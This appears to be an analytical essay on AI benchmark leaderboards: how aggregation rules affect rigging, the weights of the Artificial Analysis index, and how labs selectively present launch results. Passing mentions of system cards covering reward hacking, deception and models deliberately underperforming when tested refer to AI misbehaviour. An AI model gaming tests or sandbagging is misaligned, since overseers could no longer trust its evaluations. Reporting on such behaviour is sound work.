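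How much a developer can gain by training a model on the answers to a few tests depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines results. Suppose the leader averages 80% on ten tests and a rival averages 70%, which puts the rival 100 points behind in total. If the rival scored 40% and 50% on its two worst tests, learning the answers to those two would add 110 points and put it in front. With a mean win rate, only the rival's rank on each test would matter, not the size of its gains. It could at best go from last to first on two of the ten tests, which may not be enough to take the lead.

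The researchers calculated the minimum number of tests for every model in two real tables: HELM's version of MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, and BBH on the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 4,507 models and 24 tasks. The table gives the median across models.

| Method of combining results | MMLU subjects needed (of 57) | BBH tasks needed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
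| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Under pairwise majority, a model wins if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the tests. Mean win rate was the hardest to rig on both tables. HELM's 2025 switch from mean win rate to mean score therefore made rigging easier in this respect, but it also meant that adding a new model no longer reorders the existing ones.

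These figures rest on assumptions chosen to favor cheating, namely that training on a test produces a perfect score and never harms performance elsewhere. But the median covers all models, including many with no realistic chance of winning, and a strong contender usually needs to train on fewer tests. On MMLU, 14% of models could have reached first place by training on at most five subjects if HELM had ranked them by mean score, compared with 5% under the mean win rate. Both percentages are imprecise because they are based on only 22 models.

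BBH was also only one of the six tests in the Open LLM Leaderboard's average. A developer who mastered every BBH task could still have scored lower than rivals on the other five, so the calculation does not show how easily someone could have topped the leaderboard.

The researchers also prove that, under the mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method works for every possible table. This offers little practical protection, since ordinary software found the minimum for both of these tables. The researchers assume that a developer wants to cheat and work out what that would require, but they do not estimate how many developers would want to.

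### The Intelligence Index and its changing weights

The best-known current composite is probably the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives its weights as of November 2026.

| Category (25% each) | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
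| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

An equal split is easy to explain, but few users need all four categories equally. It also hides large differences between categories. Raschka notes in *AA Intelligence Index* that Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 overall, but 40.6 for knowledge work and only 13.0 for science. A buyer who wants help with office documents would learn more from the knowledge work score than from the total.

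For such buyers, Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes by profession. Each index's weights reflect how often each ability comes up in the field's real tasks, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% of its weight to agents' knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. If enough customers used these indexes, a developer could profit from improvements that barely changed its position in the main index.

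A test's effect on the index depends on how its score is scaled as well as on its published percentage. AA-Briefcase, which gives agents realistic business projects, produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 100 Elo points is therefore worth 5% of the test's 15% share, or 0.75 index points. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would be worth 1.5 points, even though the test's official weight would still be 15%.

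AutomationBench-AA, which sets tasks in simulated business software, accounts for harm by giving a model zero on any task where it breaks a guardrail, however much else it completed. If violations were instead one weighted part of the score, a developer could accept more of them in return for more finished work. The zero rule prevents that trade within a task, although the whole test counts for only 5% of the index.

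Artificial Analysis changes the index often. Version 4.0, in January 2026, dropped three tests that, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, leading models had largely mastered. In June, Artificial Analysis raised the share of agent tasks from 25% to 34% to emphasize them. Compared with the last September version, version 5.0 in October moved 40% of the total weight to new tests, though a quarter of that went to a revised form of an exam already in the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained a smaller update in August by saying that regular changes keep the index useful to developers.

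Frequent changes to the index make it harder to optimize a model for it. A company that starts training in the spring can't know which tests will count in the autumn, so it faces some of the uncertainty that Truong and colleagues want evaluators to create on purpose. It can still guess the general direction, since each recent version has devoted a large share of the index to coding and agentic tasks.

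It is unclear whether developers have responded to the weights. A rise in agents' abilities after June would not show that they have, because customers were also paying for agents. The weight of the General category offers a slightly better test. It fell from 25% in January to 18% in June and was back at 25% in October, and customers had no obvious reason to value general knowledge less for just those few months. But the dip was probably too short to affect many models' training.

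The tests that Artificial Analysis has removed from the index may be more useful. It dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June but has continued to run it on new models. It did much the same in October with GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. Both are now secondary metrics instead of parts of a headline metric. If developers optimize more for headline metrics, progress on these two tests should slow more than progress on similar tests that stayed in the index. A slowdown could also have another cause, because progress slows when models are close to the maximum score, which is a common reason for removing a test.

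## How companies choose the results they announce

Artificial Analysis decides which tests count toward its index, but each company decides which results to include in its launch announcements. The link between metrics and models may therefore also work in reverse, with developers picking metrics that flatter the models they have already built.

Companies that choose which results to publish after seeing the scores can mislead readers even if every score is accurate. Suppose two equally good models are compared on 20 tests, and chance decides which does better on each. Each model will win about ten, so each company can publish a table of only the tests its own model won. A company that could always do this would have little reason to worry about how its model scored on any particular test.

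### 231 benchmarks in one year

For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026), Baack, Buschek and Bohacek recorded every benchmark that 11 developers named when announcing 139 models in 2025. Seven of the developers were American or European, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and four were Chinese. The announcements for 27 models named no benchmarks. The announcements for the other 112 named 231 different benchmarks in total.

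Most of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%), were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. To rank the rest by popularity, Baack and colleagues multiplied the number of developers that named a benchmark by the number of releases that did, then took the square root. This keeps a company that releases dozens of models from determining the order by itself. AIME 2025, that year's edition of an American high school mathematics competition, came first. GPQA Diamond was second and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was third. SWE-bench Verified came seventh and Humanity's Last Exam ninth.

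Even AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common benchmark, a translation of MMLU, appeared in 24.5%. Companies also described the same test in different ways. Only 53.7% of announcements that used LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding test, and xAI moved it from "Coding" in one release to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" in another.

Some of this variety has causes other than cherry-picking. The data include models that generate images, audio or video, and tests such as competition mathematics don't apply to them. Also, 28.1% of the benchmarks first appeared in 2025, so rival companies had little time to adopt them. Despite the variety, 74.5% of the announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge.

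A company can also influence the metrics by building them. Baack and colleagues looked up where the benchmarks' authors worked.

| Benchmarks | Authors in industry | Authors in academia |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43.9% | 39.0% |
| Published in 2025 | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| All that Western developers used | 52.3% | 38.2% |
| Published in 2025, used by Western developers | 64.5% | 27.9% |

Industry's share is higher among newer benchmarks, especially those that Western developers chose, but "industry" includes companies that sell evaluations or data and don't compete with the models they test. The 36 benchmarks that developers wholly or partly created and used to report their own models' results are a more direct sign of influence. OpenAI alone created ten of them. These benchmarks can't explain most of the fragmentation, because even if no rival used any of the 36, another 110 benchmarks used by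 only one developer came from elsewhere.

Baack and colleagues also argue that criticizing a benchmark does little to reduce its popularity. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in the announcements came after that estimate. This is weak evidence for the argument, because the exam was only a few months old and its use was still spreading, and nobody knows how many more companies would have used it without the criticism.

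None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias, potential harm or safety. Baack and colleagues note that developers usually put such results in model cards, which the study left out. A model card, also called a system card, is a longer document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what risks it found.

The study also covers only one year, so it can't show whether announcements are becoming more or less alike. One researcher assigned each benchmark to a category, though the other two reviewed the choices. The most important limit for the reverse explanation is that Baack and colleagues merged different ways of scoring the same test into one entry, so their data show that a company reported AIME 2025, but not whether it chose the most flattering way to calculate the score. Two earlier disputes show how much that choice can matter.

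### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra with a score of 90.0% on MMLU and listed GPT-4 beside it with 86.4%. It also called Gemini the first model to outperform human experts, who scored an estimated 89.8% on the test.

The two models had answered under different conditions. GPT-4's score came from the usual method, in which the prompt contains five solved examples and the model answers once. Google had Gemini reason through each question and answer it 32 times. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, the software took the most common one. Otherwise, it used the model's answer without sampling. Google had set the required level of agreement using separate validation questions.

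Google labeled both methods in its announcement, and its technical report gave both models' scores under each.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| 32 reasoned answers | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini by 2.7 points |
| As Google announced them | 90.0% | 86.4% | Gemini by 3.6 points |

Google said the new method let Gemini think more carefully about hard questions instead of relying on its first impression. That is a fair reason to use the method, and Gemini also scored higher than GPT-4 when both models used it. But Google's announcement compared the higher of Gemini's two scores with the lower of GPT-4's, when it could have compared the models using the new method for both. Under the usual method, Gemini scored below GPT-4 and well below the human experts.

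### Grok 3 and the majority of 64 answers

xAI's launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 caused a similar argument over AIME 2025. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, xAI reported 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for the smaller Grok 3 mini. An OpenAI employee objected that people were comparing these with a score of 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The Grok scores used "consensus at 64," in which a model attempts each problem 64 times and the most common answer counts. OpenAI's score did not.

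Voting helps more on this competition than on yes-or-no questions, because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, and its most common wrong answer appears in 10%. In 64 attempts, it will give the right answer about 19 times and that wrong answer about six. The vote will almost certainly be right, even though a single attempt usually fails. If the model gave the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the vote would usually be wrong. The majority score therefore depends on how often the right answer is the model's most common answer, while the single-attempt score measures how often the model is right.

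With one attempt per problem, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and Grok 3 mini 82%, both below o3-mini-high. Voting had added 16 points to Grok 3's score and about 9 to Grok 3 mini's. OpenAI's o3-mini-high would have needed about 7 more points, or one question on a 15-question exam, to match Grok 3's score with voting.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, responded that OpenAI had also published misleading benchmark charts. But those charts had mostly compared OpenAI's own models with each other, so they didn't put a rival at a disadvantage. A better defense is that xAI also published its single-attempt scores, so an attentive reader could make the fair comparison. An independent researcher later drew a chart with majority-vote scores for nearly every model.

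Google and xAI both improved their apparent position without changing their models, which supports the reverse explanation. By contrast, Meta's Llama 4 announcement involved a separately tuned model, and Anthropic gave the lower of two coding scores in its text for Claude Opus 4. But Google's choice also suggests that companies aren't entirely free to choose which results to emphasize. Google reported that Gemini Ultra led on 30 of 32 academic benchmarks, so it had many other results it could have put first. It probably put so much effort into MMLU because every rival was quoting it.

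### Three late-2026 launches and their model cards

Anthropic's November 9, 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 opened with completed projects. The scores are easier to compare in the table of 14 benchmarks on the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The new models lead outright in 12 rows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with 53.9% to Fable's 51.4%. In the remaining row, AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 leads on the share of grading criteria met, which Anthropic lists first, but comes second to Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 on the Elo rating.

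Some of those leads are poor comparisons with rivals. Three rows have no score from OpenAI or Google. According to a footnote, the labs' scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, come from different tasks. In three rows, the Fable column gives the score of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, which is available only to approved organizations. Anthropic discloses all of this, but a reader who only counts first places would miss it.

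The table has no rows for calibration, hallucinations or resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. It includes Humanity's Last Exam, but only the accuracy score. The announcement has a section on safety and alignment after those on performance and science. The product page refers readers to the system card for detailed safety results.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through that card, which has sections on honesty, prompt injection and reward hacking during training. The card also includes criticism unlikely to appear in an advertisement. Anthropic described Mythos 5.2 as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after an exercise in which teams of experts used it for biological research. The phrase refers to the model's judgment of research ideas, not to calibration error like that on Humanity's Last Exam.

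OpenAI emphasized efficiency when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens by promising better results with fewer output tokens. OpenAI listed costs alongside many of the scores, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. OpenAI added that Fable's result excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model was used.

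Both companies advertised lower prices, and both now charge $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for these models, so the twentyfold difference in cost must come mainly from how many tokens each model used. OpenAI's cost per task reflects that difference, unlike Anthropic's price per token. OpenAI also had the advantage on cost. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Astra second to Fable 5.2 on the headline score but found OpenAI's models on most of the frontier between score and cost per task. This is what the reverse explanation predicts, though customers who pay by the task also have a good reason to want the figure.

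In OpenAI's GPT-6.2 announcement, the safety section comes near the end, just before prices. A separate document, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), assesses biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities and has a section called "Blocker Deception." OpenAI gave errors more prominence in September, when *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* had a section on factuality between those on professional work and coding. The GPT-6.2 announcement, two months later, had no section with that heading. OpenAI may have had nothing new to report, but no shared standard required it to give factuality results the same place again.

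Google released Gemini 4 Argon to everyone on October 13 with a post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon*, subtitled "Built to solve your hardest problems." *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, counted 19 rows in Google's results table. Argon led in 13, tied in one and trailed in five. Google ran Argon's test itself for ten of the rows. The post's text claimed a lead over other frontier models, but their names appeared only in images.

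Google chose a subtitle about hard problems for Gemini 4 Argon, although the model also had an unusually low hallucination rate to advertise. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations, and the model later had a hallucination rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience. Google published the safety results separately from the post and the model card, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers misuse, outside testing and whether the model deliberately underperforms when it notices it is being tested.

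In all three launches, capability came first and the detailed safety results were in a separate document. Some of those results would be hard to use in marketing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, with production safeguards off, the model refused malicious security requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. The cards are valuable because they include such results, but few customers will read one before choosing a model.

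Some companies include their defeats in the announcement. *The table was honest*, a post on the personal blog Onyx Digital Intelligence, describes xAI's August 2026 table for Grok 4.6, in which rival models had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks. xAI used the best published scores it could find for the rivals, whether they came from the models' developers or from someone else. It could presumably have chosen ten more flattering tests, but perhaps it thought readers would notice if the usual ones were missing.

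### Using rankings without trusting them

Sadeghi and colleagues' interviews with eight computer science researchers suggest why readers might care about leaderboard rankings. The group included five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. All eight were skeptical of leaderboards, and seven said that companies could game fixed benchmarks. One mentioned Llama 4. Even so, all eight treated rankings as a rough aid for shortening a list of candidates, but not for making the final choice.

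That finding is somewhat overstated. Five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and the interviewers showed them examples. The paper lists only three people who had used a leaderboard to narrow their options. More accurately, the few who used leaderboards distrusted them, and the others were willing to consider using them despite similar doubts.

The pressure to use a headline number was clearest in natural language processing, the field that studies language models most directly. All three researchers from that field said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the highest-scoring models. One called it "a tradition." The researchers in human-computer interaction, privacy and computer systems reported no such pressure. Reviewers had asked one researcher about not using a larger model, which the university couldn't afford to run.

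This suggests a headline number can keep its influence even if nobody believes it. A researcher who distrusts a ranking still has to satisfy a reviewer who asks about it. A buyer who uses a ranking only to make a shortlist will never try a model that isn't on the shortlist. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and academics buying through a university may behave differently from companies. But this kind of influence would explain why developers keep reporting results on tests that experts have criticized.

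### Where a shared number still binds

No benchmark appeared in even half of the 2025 announcements, which rules out the strongest form of the claim, that one leaderboard steers the whole industry. A company that did badly on one test usually had others to quote. The effect on training is less certain. Baack and colleagues point out that companies probably run many more tests internally than they announce, so developers could all be training toward the same few tests while advertising different ones.

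A company's choice of which results to announce matters less when someone else runs the tests. Artificial Analysis ranks new models whether or not their makers quote its index, and rivals can quote it too. The tests in the index seem to overlap with those that companies advertise. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 includes FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and AA-Briefcase, which each make up 15% of the index, and versions of two other tests in it, AutomationBench and Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI also quoted FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. The index may have made these tests popular, or it may have adopted them because developers already considered them good.

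Companies can make different cost claims from the same test results. When Artificial Analysis first tested Argon in September, the model cost 60% as much per task as GPT-6 Astra, but only because Google was offering a temporary 50% discount. At the standard price, it would have cost about 1.2 times as much. Google could honestly advertise the saving, while a rival could cite the higher cost.

Companies have the most freedom to omit secondary metrics, because fewer outsiders will notice if one disappears. Their freedom to choose which results to announce is therefore a weaker objection to the narrower claim that headline metrics influence developers more than secondary ones do, and it may even help explain the difference. OpenAI could drop its section on factuality from one announcement to the next, but it could not stop Artificial Analysis from ranking Astra second.

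Anthropic's table leaves out AA-Omniscience, which also counts for 15% of the index, and CritPt, a physics test on which Fable 5.2 beat every OpenAI model. Artificial Analysis ran both tests anyway. The previous Fable model had a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but that may not be why Anthropic left the test out, since it also left out the favorable CritPt result.
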